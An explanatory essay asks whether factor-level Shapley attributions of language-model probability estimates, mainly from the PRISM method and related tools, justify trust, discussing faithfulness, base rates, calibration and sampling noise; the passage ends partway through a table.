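# Do factor-level explanations of language-model predictions justify trust in them?

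## What does a factor chart claim, and what would make trust in it justified?

A factor chart explains a prediction by listing the pieces of information behind it, with a number beside each for how far it moved the result up or down. Engineers have long drawn these charts for conventional statistical models, such as one a bank trains on its past loans. Some now draw them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. If someone describes a patient and asks how likely a stroke is, the model will return a probability estimate, even though nobody trained it on stroke records for that purpose.

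*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool of this sort, called PRISM, and reports its numbers for several patients. One is an 82-year-old woman whose chance of a stroke PRISM estimated at 41 percent.

| Factor | Patient | Reference case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | yes | no | +1.64 |
| Age | 82 | 40 | +1.17 |
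| Smoking | smokes | never smoked | +0.85 |
| Heart disease | yes | no | +0.66 |
| Sex | female | male | −0.08 |
| Five others, including blood glucose and body mass index | | | 0 |
| Sum | | | +4.24 |

Each row is a factor, one piece of information the model receives about the case. The last column lists the factor contributions, also called attributions, which a chart would draw as bars. Each is calculated by comparing the patient with a reference case, here a 40-year-old man without hypertension or heart disease who has never smoked.

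The contributions are in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. The calculation starts from a base rate, the probability of the outcome before considering any details of the case. Nan and colleagues set it at 1 percent, or −4.60 in log-odds. Adding 4.24 gives −0.36, which is a probability of 41 percent. How many percentage points a bar adds or subtracts therefore depends on the risk before it is applied. The +1.64 for hypertension would raise a risk of 1 percent to about 5 percent, and a risk of 12 percent to 41 percent.

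A factor can be a piece of text as well as a table entry. When Nan and colleagues asked whether the price of Honeycrisp apples would rise, the factors were short summaries that a language model had written from an industry report. The production summary, which forecast a smaller crop, had a value of +1.76.

Tool builders turn to language models when they lack the data to train a conventional model, but they complain that simply asking for a number gives noisy and opaque answers. The answers are noisy because a model may contradict itself when asked whether an event will happen and then whether it will not. They are opaque because an answer of 41 percent, even with a few sentences of comment, doesn't show how much weight each factor received. A factor chart is meant to make the estimate less opaque, and Nan and colleagues also expect it to increase trust. Their abstract describes the pictures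 of individual factors as "helping build trust in LLM-based decision support systems". The main text reports experiments that compare estimates with recorded outcomes, but no tests with users such as doctors, lenders or farmers.

This hope is older than these tools. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, took shape around a 2016 programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe user trust as that programme's central objective, but they doubt that explanations of this kind deserve it.

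### Four claims in one chart

A reader who looks at the stroke chart may come away believing any of these:

- The bars add up to the number shown.
- The bars describe what the model's output depends on.
- The prediction is right.
- Changing the factor in the world would change the outcome.

Any of them can hold while others fail, and they call for different evidence.

Simple addition shows whether the bars add up. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this property completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the methods behind such charts, and point out that checking for it is trivial when a method guarantees it. PRISM guarantees it because it computes the bars first and then calculates the 41 percent from them. The check also detects few errors. For example, if the bars for age and hypertension were swapped, the total would still be 4.24.

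To test whether the bars describe what the output depends on, someone has to change the model's input and see how the output changes. If hypertension counts for +1.64, descriptions of the patient with and without it should produce estimates that differ, on average, by about that much. The result also depends on the reference case. The +1.17 for "age 82" is relative to a man of 40, and it would presumably be smaller relative to a man of 75. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, so a bar is incomplete without its reference case. There may also be two outputs to describe. For a football match between Manchester City and Tottenham, PRISM calculated 44 percent from its bars, while the model's direct answer was 65 percent. Bars that explain one of these figures may not explain the other.

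We can check predictions only against outcomes, and one outcome is not enough. The dataset records a stroke for the woman of 82, but 41 percent would have been an equally reasonable estimate had she stayed well. With many patients, we can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the predictions are well calibrated, about 41 in 100 patients who receive an estimate near 41 percent will go on to have a stroke.

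A chart can add up and still give the wrong risk, as the choice of base rate shows. Nan and colleagues asked the model five times for the reference case's risk, and its answers averaged 0.1 percent. In the stroke dataset as a whole, 4.87 percent of people had a stroke. The paper allows either a model's answer or historical statistics as the starting point. Replacing the 1 percent base rate with these two figures, without changing any bars, makes the same patient's risk 6.5 percent or 78 percent, respectively. All three charts add up, and all three base rates put patients in the same order of risk, because changing the base rate shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. A test of how well the tool ranks patients therefore can't show which chart's risk is most accurate.

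Whether changing a factor would change the outcome depends on the patient's body, and finding out takes a trial or observational data with defensible assumptions about what else differs between people. The +0.85 for smoking compares a smoker with someone who never smoked, but if this patient quits, she becomes a former smoker. For another patient in the same table, a man of 68, the value for former smoking is +0.60. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the benefit of quitting, because both are a language model's estimates.

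A loan example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) shows the difference between changing a model's prediction and changing the real outcome. The paper ranks each applicant's factors by contribution, sets them one after another to the average value, and records how much the model's predicted log-odds of default change. An applicant who wants the loan may care only about that change, since the score decides who gets one. A lender who wants repayment needs to know whether people who really changed those factors would default less, which the exercise doesn't test.

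Sarpong and Commey list confusing contributions with causal effects as one of the major sources of misreading where stakes are high. Afroogh and colleagues add that a model can use a factor unrelated to the outcome just to cancel noise in the other factors. An accurate chart of that model would give the factor a long bar, even though changing the factor in the world would not change the outcome.

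### Trust and reliance

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) breaks the attitude of trust into two parts. A person trusts a model when she believes that it can keep to some contract, meaning whatever behaviour she is counting on, and when she accepts being vulnerable to what it does. On this account, an experiment that asks volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust, because they have nothing to lose.

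The idea of a contract suits factor charts because each of the four claims can serve as one. Two neurologists could both say "I trust this tool" and mean different things. One may trust the 41 percent as a frequency but not trust the bars, while the other may trust the bars as a description of the model but think the model is badly informed.

Reliance is the behaviour of following the model's prediction. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should measure trust and reliance separately, using questionnaires for trust and observing what people do for reliance. People can rely on a tool they distrust because they are busy or have nothing better, and they can also say they trust a tool and then ignore it. One measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share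 of the gap between the two. A doctor who first estimates 20 percent, sees a prediction of 41 percent and settles on 30 percent has moved 10 of the 21 points, a little under half.

Neither trusting a prediction nor relying on it is good in itself. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure both, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Over-reliance is following a prediction when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. These definitions assume that advice is plainly right or wrong, but a probability becomes that kind of advice only once somebody sets a threshold, for instance by referring every patient with a predicted risk above 20 percent to a specialist.

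### When trust is justified

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model warranted when the model's trustworthiness, meaning its actual ability to keep the contract, causes that trust. Their test is to imagine tampering with that ability and ask whether the trust would change. For example, a well-funded company might produce both an accurate model and an attractive interface. Users who trust the model because of the interface won't be let down, since the model is good, but their trust is unwarranted because they would have trusted a bad model with the same interface.

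In other words, trust is justified when it rests on evidence that would have looked different had the system been unreliable. This is stricter than the usage Jacovi and colleagues report from sociology, where trust between people counts as justified if nobody betrayed it, even if the decision to trust was a lucky guess.

We can apply the test to the stroke chart by imagining that the developers quietly replaced the language model with a much worse one. The chart would still have ten rows and a total that adds up, and it would very probably still show hypertension raising the estimated risk. A doctor whose confidence came from those features would be as confident as before, but one whose confidence came from comparing past estimates with actual strokes would lose it once she repeated the comparison. Jacovi and colleagues turn this into a practical procedure, in which researchers measure people's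 trust, damage or improve the model, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. It is plausible if it looks sensible to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the example of a judge to illustrate the danger of confusing the two. The judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

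They also argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. As evidence for their bars, Nan and colleagues report in an appendix that the contributions for income, heart disease and loan default agree with well-known social and clinical patterns. This agreement is evidence that the bars are plausible, not that they are faithful. Everyone knows that hypertension raises the risk of stroke, so a reader will accept +1.64 however the model used that information.

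An implausible bar would be more interesting, but hard to interpret. It might reveal a fault in the model or in the chart, and Afroogh and colleagues complain that a user cannot tell which.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to follow the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlighting would describe how the model reached its answer.

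Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task and kind of input. There is no settled way to measure this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and the available proxies can lead to different conclusions.

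### How a chart could justify trust

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways that trust can be warranted, and illustrate both with a doctor. A patient may trust a doctor because she has a long record of correct diagnoses. The equivalent for a model is a test on cases like those it will handle in use, which requires no chart. A patient may also trust a doctor's reasoning because she cites respectable studies for her claims. Factor charts concern this second kind of trust, which is warranted only if the reader understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what the reader already has grounds to think sound. The first condition fails if the chart is unfaithful, because the reader then misunderstands how the model reasons. A reader who knows nothing about strokes cannot meet the second condition, even if the chart is clear.

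Afroogh and colleagues would not base end users' trust on explanations. They note that people took acetaminophen (paracetamol) safely for decades, although its mechanism was not fully understood, because clinical testing had shown that it worked. They want experts to verify the outputs of AI systems in the same way.

The best reply is an example from Jacovi and colleagues. In it, a model is right half the time, no better than a coin flip, but its successes cluster in one part of the population. Anyone who saw only its overall accuracy would discard it. An explanation that exposed the pattern would let a user follow the model for that group and ignore it for the rest, and her trust would be justified even though the model had not improved. A factor chart could do the same for a stroke tool if the bars looked different when the estimate was wrong and readers could see the difference.

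## How are factor contributions computed for a language model?

The +1.64 for hypertension in the stroke chart is an estimate of a Shapley value, which is a factor's contribution averaged over every possible order of revealing the factors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a factor chart, the players are the pieces of information about the case, and the winnings are the change in the prediction.

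### The Shapley value

The order matters because factors can overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's estimate of a patient's stroke risk depends as follows on what the prompt mentions:

| The prompt mentions | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | −4.6 | 1% |
| Age only | −3.4 | 3% |
| Hypertension only | −3.0 | 5% |
| Both | −2.2 | 10% |

If we reveal her age first, age adds 1.2 and hypertension then adds another 1.2. If we reveal hypertension first, it adds 1.6 and age then adds only 0.8. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value averages the two, giving 1.0 for age and 1.4 for hypertension. These sum to 2.4, the change from −4.6 to −2.2. Shapley values always sum to the full change because the steps in any order lead from the estimate with no information to the estimate with all of it.

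For any number of factors, the formula for factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here m is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that excludes i. |S| is the number of factors in S, and f(S) is the model's log-odds when the prompt mentions only those factors. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the share of orderings of the m factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With two factors, the fraction is one half, which gives the plain average above.

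The number of sets doubles with each new factor. The stroke chart's ten factors give 1,024 partial descriptions of one patient, and an exact calculation needs an estimate for each. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models reading financial text, lists this computational complexity as a notable limitation. In practice, tools estimate Shapley values from a sample.

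### How PRISM produces its bars

PRISM works through these steps:

1. Choose the factors. For a table, these are the columns. For a text, a language model lists the aspects that matter and then summarises what the text contains on each.
2. Pick one factor, such as hypertension, and put all the factors in a random order. The factors that come before hypertension form the background set.
3. In a single query, ask the model to rate the case with the background set alone and again with hypertension added.
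4. Convert both ratings to log-odds and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat with new random orders and average the differences. The average is the bar for hypertension.
6. Do the same for every other factor, add the bars to the log-odds of the base rate, and convert the total to a probability.

Random orders take care of the fraction in the formula, because each background set turns up as often as its weight requires.

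Nan and colleagues want the factors to cover everything relevant without overlapping, which is hard to achieve with text. In their Honeycrisp example, the summaries on demand and costs both mention falling retail prices. Shapley values divide the credit for a shared fact among the factors that contain it, so no single bar shows how much the fact matters.

Nan and colleagues have the model rate both versions in one query because they expect it to compare two cases more reliably than it estimates the risk of either. They cite research in which language models were better at ranking items than at scoring them one by one.

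The formulas use probabilities, but the prompts ask for a score from 1 to 10, which makes the bars coarse. If a score of 3 means 30 percent, one extra point adds 0.41 in log-odds in the middle of the scale and 0.81 between 1 and 2 or between 8 and 9. Six of the eight non-zero bars for one loan applicant have sizes between 0.42 and 0.51, roughly what a single point would produce. The −0.08 for the stroke patient's sex would result if one comparison in ten moved from 9 to 8 and the other nine stayed the same. With this conversion, the scale also has no score for risks below 10 percent, even though the stroke calculation starts from 1 percent.

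For text, the wording of the prompt also affects the bars. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the first score unless the new information "directly influences the estimation". Some of the zeros in these charts, such as the one for imports and exports in the Honeycrisp case, may be partly due to that instruction.

#### The version for tables

When the factors are table entries, PRISM saves time by putting ten pairs of records into one query. A model may overestimate the risk of a disease merely because some information is "unknown", so PRISM fills missing entries with the values of a reference case. For that case, Nan and colleagues choose values near the population average, or the most common category.

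Using a reference case changes what a factor's contribution means. In the paper's opening illustration, which has no reference case, "no heart disease" contributes −0.41 for a woman of 79. In the stroke table, it contributes exactly zero for every patient without heart disease, because the reference case doesn't have heart disease either. A zero can therefore mean that the patient matches the reference case, even if the model uses the factor.

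A factor's contribution also depends on the other factors in the case, since these supply the background sets. Nan and colleagues show this with loans. An annual income above $120,000 lowered the log-odds of default by an average of 0.65 when the loan was over $30,000, but by only 0.26 when it was under $10,000. That seems reasonable, but their blood glucose results are harder to explain. Against a reference of 90, a reading of 95 contributed +0.51 for one stroke patient, 117 contributed +0.98 for another, and 224 contributed only +0.62 for a third. Perhaps a high reading changes the estimate less in a man of 68 with heart disease than in a healthy woman of 29. But it is hard to see why a reading of 95 instead of 90 should add half a point in log-odds, and the coarse scores may be part of the reason.

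The stroke charts use ten comparisons for each of ten factors, which requires ten queries and 200 rated records per patient. This took GPT-4.1-mini an average of 92.7 seconds per patient, so a thousand patients would take about 26 hours if processed one after another. An apple-price estimate took about 330 seconds because the larger GPT-4.1 answered 35 separate queries with a paragraph for each factor. Nan and colleagues consider these times acceptable when there are not too many cases.

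### From bars to a probability

Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so the 82-year-old woman's total of 4.24 multiplies her odds of a stroke by about 69. Her odds rise from 1 to 99, the base rate of 1 percent, to about 0.7 to 1, which is the 41 percent on her chart.

Starting from the dataset's stroke rate of 4.87 percent, the same bars give an estimate of 78 percent. Without the base rate, a reader can therefore tell from the bars how the estimate compares with the starting risk, but not whether a stroke is more likely than not.

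The calculation should start from the risk of the reference case, because the bars in this chart measure the distance from that case. The dataset's average rate already includes people with hypertension, so starting there and adding +1.64 for hypertension counts part of its effect twice. That means 78 percent is probably too high, though it doesn't show that 41 percent is right. A hospital with good records could look up how often people like the reference case have strokes, but with records that good, it might not need a language model to estimate the risk.

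For text, Nan and colleagues suggest a base value of zero when nobody has prior knowledge. Zero in log-odds is a probability of 50 percent, which is itself an assumption. The seven Honeycrisp bars sum to only +0.05, because storage, demand and competition cancel the large +1.76 for production, so the published estimate of 51 percent comes almost entirely from the starting point. The bars for Manchester City against Tottenham sum to −0.24, which turns 50 percent into the published 44 percent. Since a football match can also end in a draw, one could reasonably start lower, for example at 40 percent, and the same bars would then give 34 percent.

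### How accurate are PRISM's estimates?

Nan and colleagues tested PRISM on four tables: census records (does this person earn over $50,000?), heart disease, stroke and loan default. They took 300 cases from each, half with the outcome and half without, and used two models from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most informative comparison is with the simplest alternative, which is to ask the model for a probability ten times and average the answers.

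Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a stroke has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

| Model | Test | PRISM | Ten direct answers, averaged | Standard error for PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
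| GPT-4.1-mini | Income | 0.851 | 0.816 | 0.022 |
| | Heart disease | 0.816 | 0.806 | 0.025 |
| | Stroke | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.031 |
| | Loan default | 0.655 | 0.636 | 0.031 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Income | 0.876 | 0.864 | 0.020 |
| | Heart disease | 0.844 | 0.815 | 0.022 |
| | Stroke | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.025 |
| | Loan default | 0.654 | 0.528 | 0.031 |

PRISM is ahead in seven of the eight rows, but usually not by much. The gap is more than twice the standard error only for loan default with Gemini, where Gemini's direct answers were barely better than chance. Showing Gemini ten loans that defaulted and ten that did not raised its AUROC to 0.626, which closes most of that gap without computing any bars. PRISM also had the advantage of using 200 rated records for each case, while the direct method used ten answers. Both methods rated the same people, so a paired test might show that some of the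 smaller gaps are real.

PRISM's advantage is larger on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. For heart disease with Gemini, it scored 0.832 against 0.753. One reason may be that direct answers produce many ties. In another test, Nan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1-mini often gave different patients the same value, 0.35 or 0.65.

That other test used doctors' discharge notes to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. It matters more for the case for PRISM, because conventional models already do well on tables. Among 200 patients, half of whom returned, PRISM had a lower AUROC than the average of five direct answers, both with GPT-4.1-mini (0.630 against 0.641) and with Gemini (0.659 against 0.672). PRISM did better on F1, which combines the share of flagged patients who returned with the share of returning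 patients who were flagged. The paper nevertheless describes PRISM's performance on this test as "consistently higher".

The chart shown for this test is for a patient who did return. PRISM had estimated the chance of return at 79 percent, while a direct answer put it at only 35 percent. With an AUROC of 0.63, there must also be many pairs in which the patient who did not return had the higher estimate, and those patients' charts would also have shown eight sensible-looking factors.

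The remaining tests are too small to show much. In a test on ten English football matches, PRISM gave low estimates for the matches the home team lost, but it gave estimates above 70 percent for only two of the five home wins. In a test on apple prices, it gave the highest estimate to Honeycrisp, whose price rose most, and was the only method to give the lowest to Granny Smith, whose price fell most. Nan and colleagues concede that finer comparisons between varieties are difficult.

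#### What the tests can show about the base rate

Changing the base rate does not change the order of the patients, so AUROC cannot reveal a wrong base rate. Nan and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that the same is true of the precision-recall curve and F1, because they choose the F1 threshold after seeing how the scores separate the cases.

The appendix has a test that could detect a wrong base rate. It sorts people into groups by their estimate and plots each group's average estimate against how often the outcome occurred. If the estimates are well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Because half of the test cases had strokes, compared with 4.87 percent of the full dataset, the calculation gives each stroke patient a weight of about 0.1 and everyone else about 1.9.

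Nan and colleagues report that PRISM's calibration curves stay close to the diagonal for income and heart disease, with small deviations for stroke and loans. They define a summary measure, the expected calibration error, but give no values for it. They also stress that PRISM's curves always rise, unlike those of its rivals. This is useful, but a steadily rising curve can still be far from the diagonal, as it would be if the base rate were wrong.

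The main text makes a more qualified claim, that calibration is good "if a proper base logit is selected". The base logit is the log-odds of the base rate. For stroke, the paper considers base rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, whose odds differ about tenfold, so the estimates can't be well calibrated with both. Finding out which is better requires recorded outcomes, and the tool is meant for people who have few of them.

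### Bars for words and passages

PRISM calculates a new estimate from its bars. Other tools leave the model's answer as it is and try to explain it, often by assigning a Shapley value to each piece of the prompt.

The smallest pieces of the input are tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, describes deleting or replacing tokens and recording how the log probability of the output changes. This requires access to the model's internal token probabilities. PRISM doesn't need them because it uses the scores that the model writes in its answer.

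*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why single words make poor factors: long texts contain too many words to test, deleting words at random produces broken sentences unlike anything the model normally reads, and people reason about statements rather than isolated words. In one example, a patient has "intense pain in the neck". If a tool deletes "neck" and leaves "in", the model's prediction may change more because of the bad grammar than because of the symptom. The paper's system, LLM Analyzer, uses a sentence's grammatical structure to keep such words together, so that each removal leaves a proper sentence.

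A table entry such as "Age: 50" consists of several tokens, and hiding only some of them makes no sense. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models fine-tuned on tables, therefore hides the whole entry. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applies Shapley values to language models that classify financial records without such fine-tuning.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose where to split a text into pieces. The tool removes random combinations of pieces, collects ten answers from the model for each altered text, and calculates the share that contain a chosen word, such as "no". It then estimates the pieces' Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to these shares, a method known as KernelSHAP. The bars showing these values reflect how often the model gives an answer, not a probability given in its output. With ten answers per text, the shares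 can only vary in steps of ten percentage points.

The explanation depends on how the user divides the text into factors. In one example, GPT-4o-mini correctly advises a customer who won't eat raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. With whole sentences as factors, the two most important sentences contained the relevant facts, but the user could not tell whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. When the user made phrases such as "signature and only dish" separate factors, those phrases received high values. In PRISM, a language model makes this choice, for example when it divides the apple market into seven aspects.

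This approach can also require a lot of computation. KernelSHAP's usual limit is 2,048 altered texts plus two for each piece. At ten answers each, a text with 50 pieces could require over 21,000 answers. The interactive version of CafGa stops much earlier so that users don't have to wait.

### Building the estimate from a formula

Another approach is to choose a formula for combining factors and use the language model only to fill in its numbers. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies this to questions such as whether to build a charging station at some location. A language model first imagines situations that would favour either answer and condenses them into factors, each with a few possible values. It then rates 128 random combinations of these values on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the researchers convert the ratings to percentages from 0 to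 100.

BIRD's formula gives each factor value j a probability pⱼ, the chance of the outcome given that value alone, and combines them as

p = Πpⱼ / [ Πpⱼ + Π(1 − pⱼ) ]

where Π means multiplying over all factors. BIRD adjusts the pⱼ until the formula comes close to the language model's ratings. For a particular location, the model only has to decide which factor values its description implies, and BIRD averages over the factors that remain unknown.

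The formula multiplies the factors' odds. Two factors at 75 and 60 percent have odds of 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 4.5, or a probability of 82 percent. The logarithm of each factor's odds could be shown as a bar in a chart. Unlike in PRISM, each factor value would have the same bar in every case, so a large loan would count equally against a rich applicant and a poor one.

Feng and colleagues derive this version by assuming a base rate of 50 percent, which is fine for a choice between two similar options but not for rare events. Suppose 1 percent of people have a stroke and two factors are unrelated to it. The chance of a stroke given either factor is still 1 percent, but the formula combines them into about 0.01 percent, as if both were strong evidence against a stroke. Fitting the pⱼ to overall ratings can correct the total, but the low base rate then becomes part of the factors' own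 bars, where a reader would mistake it for evidence.

BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgments in 30 percent more cases than the model's direct estimates did, but this comparison didn't test how well they predicted outcomes. When Nan and colleagues compared BIRD with PRISM on outcomes, PRISM had the higher AUROC in all eight combinations of model and table. They had to sort ages, blood pressures and other numbers into categories for BIRD, which may have reduced its accuracy.

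Several systems from 2026 try to improve on BIRD, which returns "unknown" when none of its factors fits the details of a case. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduces such failures by generating many more factors and grouping them by theme. More factors mean more overlap, so ANCHOR adds a second model in which related factors share a hidden cause, and averages the two models' results. ANCHOR's basic formula still starts by giving both outcomes an equal chance. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) learns what number a phrase like "very unlikely" should stand for instead of fixing it in advance, and lets experts edit the weights directly.

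A second system called PRISM (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts events from news. It uses the language model only to extract factors, and a separate statistical model computes the probability. It shares only its name with the Shapley method.

### Setting the starting probability first

Two forecasting systems published in September 2026 treat the starting probability as a separate problem. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditForecast, which starts with a conventional calculation where it can. To forecast whether a share price will end the month above some level, it looks up the current price and how much the price usually fluctuates, and computes a base probability from them. A language model then lists circumstances that this calculation ignores, such as a ceasefire, and assigns each a number by which to multiply the odds. A base probability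 of 40 percent with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8 would give 44 percent. The logarithms of the multipliers are factor contributions, but they are the model's own judgments, and nobody has measured them by removing factors and asking the model again.

To avoid double counting, the model must check that the base calculation does not already include any of the factors and that no two factors have the same underlying cause. PRISM has no comparable check between its base rate and its bars.

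Cao and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Unlike AUROC, the Brier score gets worse if the base rate is wrong. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the factors improved this to 0.0938. Two models built for forecasting time series scored about 0.124. Most of the accuracy on these questions therefore came from the base probability, which a bar chart of factor contributions doesn't show.

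Another language model reconstructed what happened after each of GPT-5.4's share-price forecasts and compared it with the forecast's factors. It rated 73 percent of the factors as pointing in the right direction and 66 percent as about the right size, with overstatement more common than understatement. Hindsight is an imperfect test, since a reason to expect a rise can be good even if the price then falls. Still, if bars in other tools have similar errors, roughly one in four would point the wrong way.

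The other system, LEAP (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), shows the language model one piece of evidence at a time and prompts it to rate how strongly that evidence supports each possible answer. A fixed formula combines these ratings with a starting probability, which comes from historical data if there are any and otherwise from the model's background knowledge. To find the contribution of a piece of evidence, LEAP recalculates the forecast without it. This requires no further calls to the model, so the contributions take little compute and anyone can reproduce them.

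Leaving out one factor at a time is the simplest way to compute contributions, but it often gives different answers from the Shapley value. In the invented example at the start of this section, leaving out hypertension lowers the log-odds by 1.2 and leaving out age lowers them by 0.8. These sum to 2.0, although the two factors together add 2.4. The method misses any contribution the factors share, because the remaining factor still supplies it. In the extreme case, two news articles repeat the same report, so removing either one changes nothing and both get a contribution of zero, even if the forecast depended on the report. Shapley values divide the credit equally between them.

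LEAP handles repeated reports by keeping only one item from each source. Without this step, its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.088 to 0.158. Removing the starting probability raised the error more, to 0.213. Chen and colleagues measured a lower error, 0.184, when the model read all the evidence at once and gave a forecast.

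## Do the computed contributions describe what the model does?

Shapley values have mathematical guarantees that simpler methods lack. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, all of these hold exactly:

- The contributions add up to the difference between the output with all the factors and the output with none.
- Two factors that have the same effect in every combination get equal contributions.
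- An idle factor, one that never changes the output, gets zero.

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may answer 3 percent now and 4 percent a minute later to the same question. This randomness breaks the first guarantee and weakens the other two.

### Random answers

In the invented stroke example from the previous section, the log-odds are −4.6 with neither factor, −3.4 with age alone and −2.2 with both. When age is added first, the calculation uses the age-only answer twice, to find what age adds and then what hypertension adds. Suppose the tool queries the model separately for each use and gets 3 percent the first time and 4 percent, or log-odds of −3.2, the second. Age still adds 1.2, but hypertension adds 1.0 instead of 1.2. The two contributions then sum to 2.2, although the log-odds rose by 2.4.

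Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, prove that the contributions are not guaranteed to add up to the right total if the model generates a new answer each time a description is used. The sum includes each partial description once with a plus and once with a minus, and two separate answers may not cancel. Averaging several answers for each description only reduces the error. Caching removes it by storing the first answer to each description and reusing it, which turns the model into a fixed lookup table.

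The bars are computed from one cached set of the model's answers. Clearing the cache and rerunning the calculation would produce a somewhat different chart whose bars added up just as exactly. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can therefore make a model look less random than it is in use.

They also examine two cheaper versions. One leaves out a single factor at a time. The other slides a window along the list of factors and calculates Shapley values only for the factors inside it, while the prompt always mentions the rest. With ten factors and a window of three, the four versions compare as follows:

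| Version | Queries | Adds up | Equal factors get equal bars | Idle factors get zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | 10,240 | no | if the measured effects are equal | if the measured effects are zero |
| Cached answers | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | up to 64, with caching | no | no | yes |
| Leaving out one factor | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The conditions in the first row matter in practice. With random answers, an idle factor's measured effect is rarely exactly zero, so the factor will usually get a small bar by chance. The sliding window gives equal factors unequal bars because each bar depends on the factor's neighbours, and therefore on the arbitrary order of the list.

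Naudot and colleagues tried the four versions on GPT-4.1-mini, giving it lists of four to ten symptoms and asking which disease the patient most likely had. A symptom's contribution was how far it moved the model's answer towards the answer for the full list. A second model measured this by converting each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. The standard for comparison was the bars computed from fresh answers. As the number of symptoms changed, the cached bars matched this standard most consistently, followed by the window bars and then the bars from leaving out one symptom. The standard is partly random, so even a perfect method would not match it exactly. The experiment measures only how well the other three versions reproduce a Shapley calculation, not whether the model relied on the symptoms with the longest bars.

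*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) reports similar checks on a model that answers questions about images. KernelSHAP, the sampling method that CafGa uses, meets the three guarantees on average over many samples. With 1,500 combinations of inputs, its results still deviated from all three in the tests, which the paper attributes to measurement noise.

### Which number do the bars explain?

Nan and colleagues acknowledge that the adding-up property doesn't carry over easily to language models, because a model writes its probability as text instead of computing it as a single output. PRISM's bars therefore explain the sum PRISM builds from them, which can be far from the answer the model gives when asked directly.

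In the football example, PRISM's 44 percent and the direct answer of 65 percent differ by 0.86 in log-odds. That is nearly twice the longest bar in the chart, which is +0.47 for squad quality. For the patient who returned to hospital, the gap between 79 and 35 percent is 1.9 in log-odds. Nan and colleagues suspect that the direct football answer came from an overall impression that the stronger team would win. If so, that answer depended on something that none of the bars measures.

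Some of the gap would remain even if the model were perfectly consistent, because PRISM draws separate random orders for each factor. The steps that cancel in a full Shapley calculation therefore cancel only approximately in its sample.

### Different models with the same chart

Even when the computed contributions add up exactly, they may not show how the factors combine. Suppose that a lender's model considers two factors, A and B, and that an output of 1 means approval. One version of the model approves an application only if both factors are present, for example a steady job and a clean credit record. Another approves it if either is present, for example a steady job or a guarantor. A third adds half a point for each factor present.

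| | Needs both | Needs either | Adds half for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither factor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Output with B only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
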